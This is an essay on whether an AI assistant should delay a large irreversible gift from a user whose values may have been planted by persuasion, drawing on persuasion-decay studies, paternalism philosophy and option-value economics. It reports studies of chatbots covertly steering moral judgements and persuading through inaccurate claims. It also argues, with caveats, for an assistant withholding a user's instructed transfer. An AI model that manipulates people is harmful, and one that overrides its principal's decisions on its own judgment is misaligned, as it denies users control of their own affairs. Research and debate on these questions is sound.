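Most legal delays are much shorter than these follow-ups. To estimate what a short delay achieves, suppose that 40% of a persuasive effect remains after 30 days and that the same proportion of what is left fades every day. This is exponential decay, and the share remaining after *t* days is

0.4^(*t*/30).

About 91% of the effect remains after three days and about 65% after 14 days, so a three-day cooling-off period would remove less than a tenth of it.

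Real decay may not follow this curve. If it did, only about 0.01% of the effect would be left after ten months, far below the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026. Some of the effect must fade more slowly than the rest. It may be that 14% is permanent and the rest decays exponentially, or that the effect follows a power law, fading quickly at first and then more slowly. The table compares the three curves, each set so that 40% remains after 30 days.

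| Time since the conversation | Exponential | 14% permanent, rest exponential | Power law, (1 + *t*)^−0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 91% | 90% | 69% |
| 14 days | 65% | 63% | 49% |
| 30 days | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 180 days | 0.4% | 14% | 25% |
| 300 days | 0.01% | 14% | 22% |

The ten-month result is compatible with either of the last two curves, because its margin of error runs from roughly 3% to 26% of the original effect. Yet these curves give very different answers for a short delay. After three days, a tenth of the effect has gone on one and almost a third on the other. Only a follow-up within the first few days could settle which is closer. (The one-month and ten-month figures also come from different experiments with different AI models, so joining them into one curve is only a sketch.)

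An average also doesn't show how much each person's opinion changed. If 40% of an average effect remains, everyone may have kept 40% of their change in opinion, or four in ten people may have kept all of it while the others returned to their original opinions. A delay would stop different transfers in the two cases.

Suppose that everyone's support for a cause fades back toward its old level at the same exponential rate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the saver's support has risen from 20 to 90, and the saver will send the money as long as it is above 50. Support falls to about 84 after three days, 66 after 14 and 48 after 30, so the saver would still send the money after two weeks but not after a month. Another person whose support had risen only from 20 to 60 would drop below 50 within ten days. With these invented numbers, a short delay mostly protects people who were barely persuaded.

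### Religious commitments

Conversion to a demanding religious movement better matches the depth of the saver's change. In Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church, most people who joined left voluntarily within two years.

This rate of departure is high for such a serious commitment, but slow compared with the length of a cooling-off period. If half of all recruits leave over two years at a steady rate, just under 3% leave in any one month and about 16% in six months. Using 3% instead of the earlier guess for *r* reverses the result for the saver. With a 1 in 10 chance that someone planted the values, a month's delay would save about £285 on average but cost £330 in interest, and six months would save about £1,600 but cost £2,000.

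Barker's "most" could mean well over half, and new recruits may be the most likely to leave, in which case a delay soon after joining would cover more of the departures. Leaving a movement is also only a rough measure of losing faith in it. Some people leave because they are exhausted or have fallen in love with an outsider, but still believe. Others stop believing but stay for a long time because their friends, home and work are all inside the movement.

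### Moral judgements

Some changes in moral judgement show no sign of fading over two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating. For acts that people had judged harshly, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. For acts they had judged mildly, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. The changes during those two weeks were not statistically significant.

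Teng and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on conformity, in which people who had moved towards a group's opinion usually moved back within about three days. If that difference is real, a three-day wait would suit someone who had gone along with a group much better than someone who had been persuaded by arguments.

The study is small, however, and its design leaves some doubt. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate something a second time. Ratings of the cases that participants didn't discuss in moral terms didn't change, but they averaged about 5.4, so they had little room to move. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this tendency as the explanation. They also found that the chatbot's overall influence on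 how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers had disappeared after two weeks.

People's moral choices also shift when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. They based their choices on features such as the years of life a successful transplant would add, the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time so that participants wouldn't recognise them. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

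Many participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case an AI system that learns from their choices should ignore the change. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and then the system should follow it. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a particular person's choices alone can't show which is right. The researchers therefore recommend also collecting people's reasons.

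The saver's assistant would face the same problem if the saver cancelled the transfer on day 20, because the manipulation may have worn off or the saver may just have had a bad day. This kind of variation affects any rule that requires people to confirm a decision several times. Suppose someone's wish is stable, but they give an untypical answer one time in ten. If they must confirm three times and their answers are independent, they have a 27% chance of saying no at least once. Some of the people a delay appears to save would therefore have changed their answer anyway, and might have changed it back the next day.

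### What happens during the wait

In the persuasion experiments, persuaders usually left participants alone after speaking to them about an issue. Effects fade more easily under those conditions, which the saver doesn't have. On the exponential curve, about 3% of the remaining effect disappears each day, so a group that phones every evening needs to restore only that 3% to keep the saver's conviction at full strength. That is much easier than persuading the saver in the first place. The saver also knows the callers by now, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people can be unusually open to messages from someone they know and trust.

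There is little direct evidence on whether repeated conversations with an AI sustain or compound the effect, and the 2026 follow-up leaves the question open. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help, from 770 Italian adults who discussed the same topic with an AI model in four weekly sessions. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) tested AI avatars that encouraged Americans to choose sustainable products, with a second conversation as a booster about two months later. Only 287 of the 576 participants came back, and the later results reflect all the conversations, so they can't show how long the effect of the first one lasted.

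Contact with a group doesn't always sustain a conviction. Barker's recruits lived among believers, and most still left. Daily life in a movement encourages people but also gives them reasons to doubt, because they see how the leaders behave and what the work is like. A saver who talks to the group only by phone, or only to a chatbot, may never see the things that would discourage them.

Waiting can also entrench a view. The saver has to explain the request to the assistant, perhaps to a bank and probably to worried relatives, and repeats the case for the cause each time. If the group says that outsiders always try to obstruct its supporters, the delay seems to confirm this, much as a bank's warning does when a fraudster has predicted it. A saver who has told everyone about the gift would also be embarrassed to back out.

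A delay can also help by leaving time for new information. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded mainly by making many factual claims. Under the most persuasive conditions, a conversation of a few minutes contained about 22 checkable claims, and about 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The saver probably wouldn't notice these errors unaided. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was wrong.

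Someone who checked the claims during the wait could therefore find errors. Corrections may still not change the saver's mind, because the true claims were about as persuasive as the false ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A saver who learns that a quarter of the group's statistics are wrong can still care about the cause because of the rest. Costello's experiment is more encouraging, since evidence aimed at each person's own reasons weakened beliefs they had held before the study. But the participants had agreed to the conversation, and someone had to supply the evidence, so the experiment didn't test the effect of waiting two months without it.

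### Fading and being right

If the saver's enthusiasm fades, that does not necessarily mean the old values were the real ones. In the donation experiment, the wish to help Save the Children faded within months, but few people would call that wish a mistake or the earlier indifference wiser. People also lose interest in exercise, languages and old friends, and often regret it.

Persistence is not a sign that a change was legitimate either. The shifts in moral judgement in Hong Kong lasted for two weeks, although a chatbot had caused them covertly and participants found it no more convincing than the neutral one. A benign change can last just as long. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations with an AI made people more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge, and the whole effect was still there after 14 days.

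The saver's earlier values were influenced too, by friends, colleagues and newspapers that had reinforced them for years. Many of those friends and colleagues are still around during the wait. If the group stops calling but the old friends keep in touch, the saver will probably drift back towards the friends' views, whichever side has the better arguments. *Moral Change or Noise?* asks whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither. If the saver cancels on day 28, the assistant has a good reason not to send the money, but the cancellation doesn't show which set of values was better.

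## Does delay respect the autonomy of someone whose values have changed?

If nobody can show which of the saver's values are better, the assistant can't defend a delay by claiming to know what the saver really wants. The delay needs a justification that holds whichever values are better. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in arguments about paternalism, or interfering with people against their will for their own good. Several of them allow a brief interference to find out whether a person means what they are doing. But they were considering people acting from ignorance, drink or despair, which is different from acting on changed values.

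### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not coerce adults for their own good. One of his examples seems to be an exception. If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, an official or a passer-by may seize them and turn them back. Mill thinks this hardly infringes their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the person "does not desire to fall into the river".

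Mill's bridge example justifies very little force. If there is time to warn the traveller, a warning should be enough. Mill adds that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, only the traveller can judge whether the reason for crossing is good enough. Others may then warn the traveller but not restrain them, unless the traveller is a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty".

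The saver has already had the warning and knows they won't get the £100,000 back. On Mill's account, the assistant should probably make the payment, unless months of daily persuasion count as "absorption". But if that word covered every intense conviction, officials could stop most converts from acting on their new beliefs.

Mill thought people must generally be free to give advice, but he was less certain about those who profit from encouraging others in something harmful, such as the owners of gambling houses. He saw considerable force in the argument that people should choose "as free as possible from the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for gain, but declined to say whether it was strong enough to justify punishing the owner and not the gambler. At most, the argument supports restricting the group that persuaded the saver, whereas a delay restricts the saver.

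The rules Mill accepts for selling poisons are closer to a delay. He would let the state require sellers to label a poison and record who bought it and why, because this barely hinders an honest buyer. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. A thirty-day wait burdens the saver more than signing a register would, but it doesn't require anyone's approval.

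### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

In *Social Philosophy*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed the bridge example into a general rule that depends on how voluntary a choice is. (The book's section on paternalism reprints a 1971 article.) A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and acts under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol and immature reasoning all make a choice less voluntary. This matters to Feinberg because he thinks a nonvoluntary choice is as alien to a person as someone else's choice would be, so preventing it doesn't override their will.

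Feinberg lets the state stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when the state has to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary.

Suppose a police officer sees a man about to chop off his own hand with an axe. The officer may use force to stop him, because hardly anyone would do this voluntarily. A tribunal then examines the man. If the evidence shows that he is calm, competent and free, and he still wants to cut off his hand, the tribunal must let him, however foolish its members think the choice, because they decide only whether it is really his. The stronger the initial presumption that nobody would choose such a thing, the stronger the evidence required should be.

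Feinberg also imagines a patient asking a doctor for a harmful drug, in three versions.

| What the patient says | Feinberg's answer |
|---|---|
| The drug is harmless (a mistake) | The state backs the doctor, because the patient isn't knowingly choosing the harm |
| I want the drug because it will harm me | The request is so odd that the state may presume it isn't voluntary, but a patient who convinces an objective panel may have the drug |
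| I know the risk, and the pleasure is worth it | It depends on the drug |

Feinberg finds the third version the most troublesome. If the drug causes an hour of mild euphoria and then a violently painful death, the state may again presume that the choice isn't voluntary. If the drug is more like tobacco, with grave risks after decades of use, many normal people make the same choice. The state may then keep reminding people of the dangers, and perhaps tax the drug, but not ban it. Feinberg warns that a state with the power to declare someone's philosophical convictions "sick" will inevitably misuse it.

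The saver is most like this third patient. They know the cost and have a conviction about what is worth paying for.

Philosophers call Feinberg's position soft paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) explains that a soft paternalist would stop the traveller only to find out whether they know about the bridge. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop even a traveller who knows and wants to cross anyway.

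Soft paternalism supports a delay for investigation, so someone has to use the time to investigate, and the delay should end once they have their answer. A thirty-day delay in which nobody asks the saver anything would need another justification.

### Dworkin's insurance argument

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), offers a justification for paternalism based on consent. The clearest case is Odysseus, who knows the Sirens' song will make him want to be released, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to free him. The sailors may refuse his pleas because he asked them to.

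Most people have made no such request. But they know that they are sometimes irrational, ignorant or weak-willed, so Dworkin thinks it would be prudent for them to take out "social insurance policies" by letting legislators restrict them in limited ways. He tests a restriction by asking whether fully rational people would agree to it in advance.

Dworkin applies this to suicide. He argues that rational people would have no reason to accept an absolute ban, but could reasonably accept an enforced waiting period, because anyone can become temporarily afraid or depressed and suicide is irreversible. He compares this to the cooling-off period before a divorce. He also imagines a "Suicide Board" of a psychologist and someone the applicant picks. The applicant would have to talk to the board but wouldn't need its approval. If no practical arrangement could be found, Dworkin would accept having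 no restriction.

Unlike Feinberg's, this argument can justify delaying people who are acting voluntarily. They lose some time, much as a homeowner whose house never burns down loses the premium. The argument's weakness is that nobody actually agreed to the arrangement. Dworkin admits that a dispute over what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values.

Disagreements about values raise a further difficulty. Dworkin takes from Robert Nozick the example of a man who jumps out of a window believing that he will float upwards. Most people would restrain him, because he doesn't want to be hurt. Dworkin contrasts him with a driver who knows the accident statistics but won't wear a seat belt because fastening it is such a nuisance. He thinks the driver gives inconvenience an irrational weight and would admit this after a serious accident. Even so, he concedes that people are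 "genuinely more reluctant" to accept interference when the disagreement is about values.

There is even more reason to be reluctant to interfere with the saver. The injured driver would probably come to agree with Dworkin, but the saver will regret the gift only if the old values come back. Dworkin's waiting period also protects against decisions made in temporary states, whereas the saver's new values may last for years.

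A 30-day delay demands less of a saver than a seat-belt law demands of a driver. The law overrules the driver's priorities on every journey, but the saver can act on their new values on day 30. People who would never let anyone overrule their values might still agree to wait a month before spending most of their savings on newly adopted values.

### When a captured principal passes the test

If the saver went before Feinberg's tribunal, its members would find someone calm and well informed, under no threat, who had made the same request many times. The saver would pass, and so would many captured principals.

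No test can pick out captured principals, people whose values were planted, if they pass it about as often as everyone else, so the tribunal would learn little. Suppose, using invented figures, that one request in ten comes from a captured principal, and that 90% of captured principals pass, compared with 95% of people with values of their own. A pass then lowers the chance that the values were planted from 10% to only about 9.5%. If instead one applicant in ten is drunk, and 5% of drunk applicants pass compared with 95% of sober ones, a pass lowers the chance of drunkenness from 10% to about 0.6%.

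Feinberg's standard does cover some of them. If the saver supports the cause only because of a lie, the choice rests on misinformation. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson calls such a wish a "false desire", one that would disappear if the person learned the truth. Arneson reads Feinberg's standard as allowing others to delay an action based on a false desire until they can correct the mistake.

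This is a good reason to check the group's claims during the delay. But if the saver still wants to give after hearing the corrections, there is no false desire left to remove.

Feinberg treats being calm, informed and uncoerced as good evidence that a choice is a person's own. This test works when the concern is that someone is drunk or has been misled. To apply it to planted values, the tribunal would also need to know how the saver came to hold them and which ways of acquiring values are acceptable.

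### Which changes of values are legitimate?

Feinberg partly answers this elsewhere in the same book, where he discusses how citizens may try to change public morality. He allows argument, persuasion and personal example, but not force or fraud. The saver's group may have used only arguments, though one-sided ones repeated every evening for months, and Feinberg would probably count that as legitimate.

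In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) uses a broader standard, under which an influence is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. He adds that manipulated choices may benefit the manipulator and not the chooser. This undermines one of Mill's reasons for deference, which is that people's voluntary choices are evidence of what is good for them, or at least endurable.

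In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen (2024) focuses more on what people do with values they get from outside. Nguyen describes two travellers who refused to go to the opera with a friend because it wouldn't add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Value capture happens when someone adopts a ready-made value, such as a step count, without adapting it to their own life, and it comes to dominate their decisions. They may have agreed to this with full knowledge, but Nguyen thinks it can still harm them, because people do better with values they have adjusted in light of experience.

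By contrast, after a friend taught Nguyen to love jazz, Nguyen gradually developed tastes that differed from the friend's. The assistant could look for similar signs that the saver has tailored the cause to themselves, such as arguing with the group, rejecting some of its ideas and finding their own reasons for giving. A saver who repeats the group's slogans and gives exactly the sum it suggested may not have done so.

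That would be useful evidence, but it could mislead in both directions. Many sincere believers accept a creed whole, and a chatbot that has talked to the saver every day can tailor its message so closely that the values it plants suit the saver very well. Nguyen doesn't offer the account as a way to detect manipulation, says that value capture isn't always wrong, and remains undecided about whether it violates autonomy.

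Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* develops the same argument.

Ammann judges a change in values by the process that produced it, not the resulting values. She gives most weight to how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who suspects there is more to jazz than they can hear, and keeps going to concerts until they love it, has changed legitimately, while someone who comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion has not. A person whose video app keeps recommending jazz falls somewhere in between. Ammann presents this as a starting point, not a complete theory.

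Ammann's account is probably the easiest of these to apply to the saver, because it depends partly on events that leave a record. The assistant could ask whether the saver ever took a week off from the group, and what happened when the saver expressed doubts. The answers might justify ending the delay early or looking further into the case, but they would rarely settle it, because a skilled persuader may never need to stop anyone from leaving.

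### Arneson's criticism of Feinberg

Arneson thinks we put too much weight on whether a choice is voluntary enough, and warns against making "a fetish of voluntary choice". Voluntary choices can lead to one disaster after another, and a lucky person can have a very good life without ever deliberating carefully.

Arneson thinks Feinberg has to answer both hard antipaternalists and hard paternalists. Hard antipaternalists would leave competent adults alone even when their choices are impulsive. A man who decides on a whim to race his car along a foggy road may be acting entirely in character and proud of living that way. If Feinberg replies that the man needs protection from a terrible outcome, hard paternalists can ask why a calmer driver facing the same outcome doesn't need protection too.

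Arneson's main example is Tom, the "Pouting Young Adult". Tom wants to kill himself after a disappointment, such as losing a job he wanted or a rabbit he had hoped to adopt. He isn't mentally ill, and he knows that he would get over it. If his choice is voluntary enough, Feinberg's principles require others to let him act on it. Arneson thinks this shows that the principles are seriously flawed.

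Arneson also objects on grounds of fairness. Through no fault of their own, some people are much worse than others at making decisions. They gain most from sensible paternalism, so a strict rule against it favours people who are already likely to do well. Feinberg's tribunal might have a similar bias, because articulate applicants would find it easier to convince the tribunal that their choices were voluntary. A captured principal who had been well coached could have the same advantage.

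William Edmundson defended Feinberg in *Comments on Richard Arneson's "Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism"* (2005), arguing that Arneson plays down the drawbacks of hard paternalism. One is that Arneson's alternative needs an "ideal-regarding" concept of interests, on which what is good for people can depend on ideals they don't share. For the saver, that could mean a bank or an AI company deciding which causes deserve £100,000. Edmundson allows that the drawbacks may be worth accepting. Russ Shafer-Landau once found Feinberg's case convincing but had become less sure of it by *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005).

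Arneson is right that voluntariness can't be the only thing that matters. But his criticism is a challenge to the promise to comply when the wait is over, not to the delay itself. If hard paternalism is sometimes justified, delaying Tom or the saver is easier to defend, and the harder question is why anyone should let them go ahead afterwards.

### Old values, converts and people who leave

Another objection is that a delay favours the old self, because the saver's money stays where they put it under their old values until the delay ends. If the assistant could renew the delay whenever it had doubts, it could stop the saver from ever acting on their new values. In Ammann's terms, that would be forestalling a change that may have been legitimate.

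The saver has held two sets of values, so saying they should follow their own doesn't help. Nir Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes judging people's values by a standard within their own outlook, which includes their "true" or "ideal" self, from judging those values by an outside standard. To apply the internal standard to the saver, someone would first have to decide which outlook contains the true self. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes the same puzzle for a person who is deciding whether to have a child and expects parenthood to change what they care about.

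Hoping that the saver will be grateful later doesn't settle whether delay respects their autonomy, either. Dworkin describes parental authority as a bet that the child will come to see the point of the restrictions, but the saver is an adult. Arneson explains that on Feinberg's view, a person's later approval can't justify interfering with a voluntary choice now. For example, young people may choose to smoke even though they know that older smokers tend to regret it. And the saver will probably be grateful only if the new values fade.

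The best reply is that a short delay treats the two selves more equally than it first seems to. The new self can still give away the money after the assistant waits 30 days, but a returning old self can't get it back if the assistant pays at once. This difference is a reason to be more careful about irreversible decisions, but it supports only a delay that ends.

The objection is stronger when the person is trying to leave a community or relationship. Suppose a woman who grew up in a strict religious community has stopped believing and wants to move out. Her change of values is recent, and her family may insist that outsiders have manipulated her. If she has to wait, she stays with the people who are pressing her to remain, and her old values may be the ones that came from manipulation. Someone leaving a controlling partner is in a similar position and also risks violence.

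A person escaping manipulation can look much like one who has just fallen for it. A rule that delays every action based on new values would therefore sometimes help the manipulator by slowing the victim's escape.

Mill suggests a way to limit this damage. He thought that people who have bound themselves to each other should be free to release each other, and that hardly any commitment, except perhaps one about money, should be irrevocable. On this view, delaying someone who wants to make an irrevocable commitment is easier to justify than delaying someone who wants to leave one, because the saver can't undo the gift, while the woman can return after moving out.

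The distinction isn't always clear. Leaving a community can permanently separate someone from their family, and a fraudster could describe a payment as the price of freedom. But exempting decisions to leave would protect many of the people whom a general delay would hurt most.

### How far content-neutral delay answers the objections

A content-neutral rule might impose a thirty-day wait on every irreversible transfer of more than half of a person's savings. The saver would have to wait, as would someone endowing a university or giving everything to their children. Bank staff wouldn't have to decide whether a belief was reasonable or where it came from. The rule would also have applied to the saver before their values changed, so it doesn't directly favour the old values.

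This largely answers the worry that officials will use delays against beliefs they dislike, but it doesn't make the burden equal, because major changes of belief often lead to major decisions. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 customers have recently changed their values, and 30% of them want to make such a transfer within a year, compared with 5% of the other 900. The rule delays 30 people from the first group and 45 from the second, so recent converts are 10% of the customers but 40% of those who have to wait.

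A content-neutral rule also gets little support from Feinberg's argument. He presumes that a choice isn't voluntary based on its content. The officer stops the man with the axe because hardly anyone would choose to do what he is doing. The same reasoning would make a gift to an obscure cause more suspicious than a gift to a famous university. A rule that ignores the cause avoids this bias, but it delays people whose choices nobody has particular reason to doubt. The judges who struck down New Mexico's gun waiting period made a similar complaint.

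Dworkin's insurance argument is a better basis for such a rule because it doesn't require suspicion of any individual. People who don't know what they will come to believe, or who might try to influence them, have some reason to accept a short wait that applies to everyone. They have much less reason to accept a long one, since they may also change their minds for good reasons and want to act on their new values.

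The rule should be neutral about how the wait is used as well as what triggers it. If the assistant spends the thirty days arguing for the saver's old opinions, it is taking sides, even if only the size of the transfer triggered the delay. Feinberg thinks it is illegitimate for a government to use its power to influence moral beliefs when no harm to others is involved. An AI assistant that controls someone's money has a similar kind of leverage.

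### Delay chosen in advance

The saver would have less to complain about if they had asked for the delay. A year earlier, they could have told the assistant to hold any gift above £10,000 for thirty days, whatever they later said. The assistant would then be relying on actual consent, as Odysseus's crew did, rather than on a guess about what rational people would accept.

Feinberg's idea of personal sovereignty supports such an arrangement because, as Arneson describes it, people may bind themselves voluntarily, so that an earlier choice can rightfully limit a later one. But Odysseus knew which song he would hear and that he would want to be freed only while he could hear it, whereas the saver knew nothing about the cause. If the new values are permanent, the earlier self who set the rule and the later self who has to obey it disagree about what matters, and it isn't obvious why the earlier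 one should win.

Advance consent is a strong defence of a short delay but a much weaker defence of a ban. An instruction never to give to a political or religious cause would let a person's old values override their new ones indefinitely, while an instruction to wait thirty days only gives the person time to consider the old values before acting.

A delay that people must choose for themselves also protects only those who choose it in time. Many never will, and some will do so only after the manipulation has begun, perhaps on a manipulator's advice. For those who don't choose in time, a default delay still depends on Dworkin's hypothetical agreement, although letting people opt out beforehand would bring it closer to real consent.

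### The least restrictive alternative

Dworkin ends with two limits on paternalistic laws. First, the authorities must meet a high standard of proof for both the harm and its probability. He adapts a maxim from criminal law: "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". Second, if there is a way to achieve the same end without restricting liberty, society must use it, even at great expense or inconvenience.

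For the saver, milder measures would include a clear warning, a written record of their reasons and an offer to check the group's claims. A compulsory conversation modelled on the Suicide Board would restrict them a little, perhaps for only an hour, and letting them pick one of the participants would make it less one-sided. The assistant should consider these measures before a thirty-day wait. If the saver had misunderstood something, a conversation might be enough.

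The principle of using the least restrictive measure answers the complaint that delay is a crude response to confusion or haste. It helps less with a settled change of values, because the milder measures may do nothing and there is little evidence that a month's wait would do more. A delay must achieve its aim to be the least restrictive way of achieving it, so Dworkin's burden of proof then counts against the delay.

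The two limits matter most when the thirty days are over. Suppose the saver has seen the corrections, talked to someone they trust and still wants to give. To extend the delay, the assistant would need new evidence, such as signs that the group had lied or punished the saver for expressing doubts. The saver's refusal to change their mind wouldn't count as evidence, because a person with sincere new values would refuse too.

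## How much should deference depend on whether a decision can be undone?

Under reversibility-weighted deference, the saver's assistant would send £20 to the cause immediately, take a little longer over a large gift that the saver could reclaim, and take longest over one that nobody could reclaim.

The idea comes from both ethics and economics. Philosophers have argued that people should have to show more clearly that a choice is their own when they can't reverse it. Economists have shown that an irreversible choice has an extra drawback if waiting would bring useful information. Neither argument exactly fits the case of a captured principal.

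### Feinberg's movable standard

In 1971 Feinberg used a single level of voluntariness to decide which choices others may interfere with. In *Harm to Self* (1986), his later book on paternalism, he let the required level vary with what is at stake. Hardly any real choice is perfectly voluntary, since subtle manipulation, tiredness or even a headache can count against it, so Feinberg asks only whether a choice is "voluntary enough" given the stakes.

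The required level rises with the severity and probability of the harm. If someone is about to spread cherry jam on their toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may mention the mistake but should not grab the knife. If they are about to put arsenic on their eggs, the friend must step in and find out whether they know what it is. A 20% chance of serious injury may call for a less demanding test than a 50% chance.

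The level also rises with irrevocability, because if we wrongly judge an irrevocable choice to be voluntary, we can never correct the mistake. This can conflict with the rule about gravity. Death is equally final for everyone, but Feinberg thinks it may do little harm to an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable illness. So he would accept weaker proof of voluntariness from that patient than from a depressed young person, though never very weak proof.

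Feinberg imagines that heroin is legal and a rich man wants to start taking it. If the man thinks he could stay on a steady, harmless dose for life, his choice isn't voluntary enough. If he knows the danger but doesn't fully appreciate it, meeting advanced addicts might help. If he then fully appreciates the danger and still wants the drug, Feinberg counts his choice as voluntary even by the raised standard. The assistant could similarly put the saver in touch with people who gave the cause their savings, but it would have to accept the saver's answer afterwards.

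Feinberg would not raise the standard just because the goal seems unworthy of the risk, since that would impose someone else's values. But he would make sure the person knew of any safer way to reach the same goal. If the saver hadn't realised they could give the cause the interest and keep the capital, the assistant should tell them. If the saver still prefers to give everything, they may do so.

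Months of friendly persuasion are hard to place on this scale. Feinberg's examples of subtle manipulation are subliminal messages, post-hypnotic suggestion and "sleep-teaching", all much stranger than a nightly phone call. He also suggests that in most contexts a voluntary choice faithfully expresses a person's settled values. The saver's values are only a few months old, so they may not be settled, but there is no obvious date on which a value becomes settled.

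In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill made an exception to his view that people are the best judges of their own interests for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for them in the distant future. Mill thought people deserve trust because they learn from experience, but such a person decides before having the experience and can't act on it later. The saver has never lived without savings, and by the time they know what it is like, the money will be gone.

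### What waiting is worth when there is more to learn

The economic argument began with decisions about developing wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the usual cost-benefit analysis makes irreversible development look better than it is, because it compares developing now with preserving forever and leaves out the option of waiting to learn more. Claude Henry showed the same thing that year.

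Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming. Cleared land earns 50 now and 50 in the next period. The standing forest is worth 20 now. In the next period it will be worth 120 if scientists find valuable plants in it and 10 if they don't, with equal probability. The landowner will know by then whether they have found any.

| Choice | Value now | Average value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
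| Clear the forest now | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Preserve it for ever | 20 | 65 | 85 |
| Wait, then choose | 20 | 85 | 105 |

If clearing and preserving were the only choices, the landowner should clear. But a landowner who waits can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 120 and clear it for 50 if it doesn't, which gives the average of 85 in the last row. Waiting therefore beats the best immediate choice by 5, even though the landowner gives up 30 in the first period. OECD's *Quasi-option value* calls this gain "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older use of "option value" in environmental economics. The argument doesn't assume that the landowner dislikes risk, since it compares only averages.

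If the landowner could restore a cleared forest at no cost, the best plan would be to clear it now and restore it if the plants turned up, for a total of 135. If clearing were irreversible but nobody was going to look for the plants, waiting would be worth only 85, and the landowner should clear at once. So irreversibility is a reason to wait only if the landowner is also unsure and expects to learn something.

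The few attempts to measure this value have given very different results. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that this value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing now instead of learning for another year was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay.

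For the saver, useful information might be the cause's accounts or a conversation with a former member. But the model assumes that the landowner will know more in the next period and still want the same things, while the saver's preferences may change without any new information. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) comes closer to the saver's case because it considers uncertainty about future preferences, which it finds can be a powerful reason to conserve.

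The option-value argument is convincing for a government acting for people who aren't born yet, but less so for a saver newly converted to a cause. A saver who fears losing their faith in the cause has a reason to give the money today. To them, keeping the choice open means leaving it to a future self who will choose badly. Option value supports a delay only if the assistant gives some weight to what the saver will want later, and the saver may not accept that it should.

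The landowner's choice was also all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, points out that some of the standard conclusions need changing when people can choose a level in between. The saver could give £5,000 now and see what the cause does with it, and this small step may provide information that waiting wouldn't.

### The sliding scale in medicine

Doctors have long had to decide how far to defer to a patient who makes a dangerous choice. The law usually lets patients decide for themselves if they have decision-making capacity, which is roughly the ability to understand the relevant information, weigh it and reach a decision. If they lack it, someone else decides. People have these abilities to different degrees, so an assessor has to judge how much is enough.

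In the 1980s the bioethicist James Drane proposed three standards of capacity, with the strictest for the most dangerous choices. Buchanan and Brock (1986), in *Deciding for Others*, also argued that the standard should vary with the expected harm. Under this approach, which became known as the sliding scale, a confused patient might be judged competent to choose between two similar antibiotics but not to refuse treatment that would save their life.

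The Court of Appeal in London took the same view in *Re T* (1992), where Lord Donaldson gave the best-known English statement of the sliding scale: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The patient had refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The judges found that her mother's influence had undermined the refusal.

In *Risk and Capacity*, Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023) give an example much like the saver's. Two people recovering from head injuries each want to make a risky investment. One would stake a tiny fraction of his savings and the other nearly everything. On a sliding scale, an assessor could find them equally impaired and still let only the first go ahead.

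Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works and found that 22 supported varying the required level of ability with risk. Supporters most often argued that this matches how people already judge capacity, or that it balances a patient's freedom against their welfare. Seven of the works compared the mistake of letting an incapable patient come to harm with the mistake of overruling a capable one. The first mistake becomes worse as the possible harm grows, so the assessor should take more care to avoid it. Few supporters explained in detail how to balance freedom against welfare or one mistake against the other.

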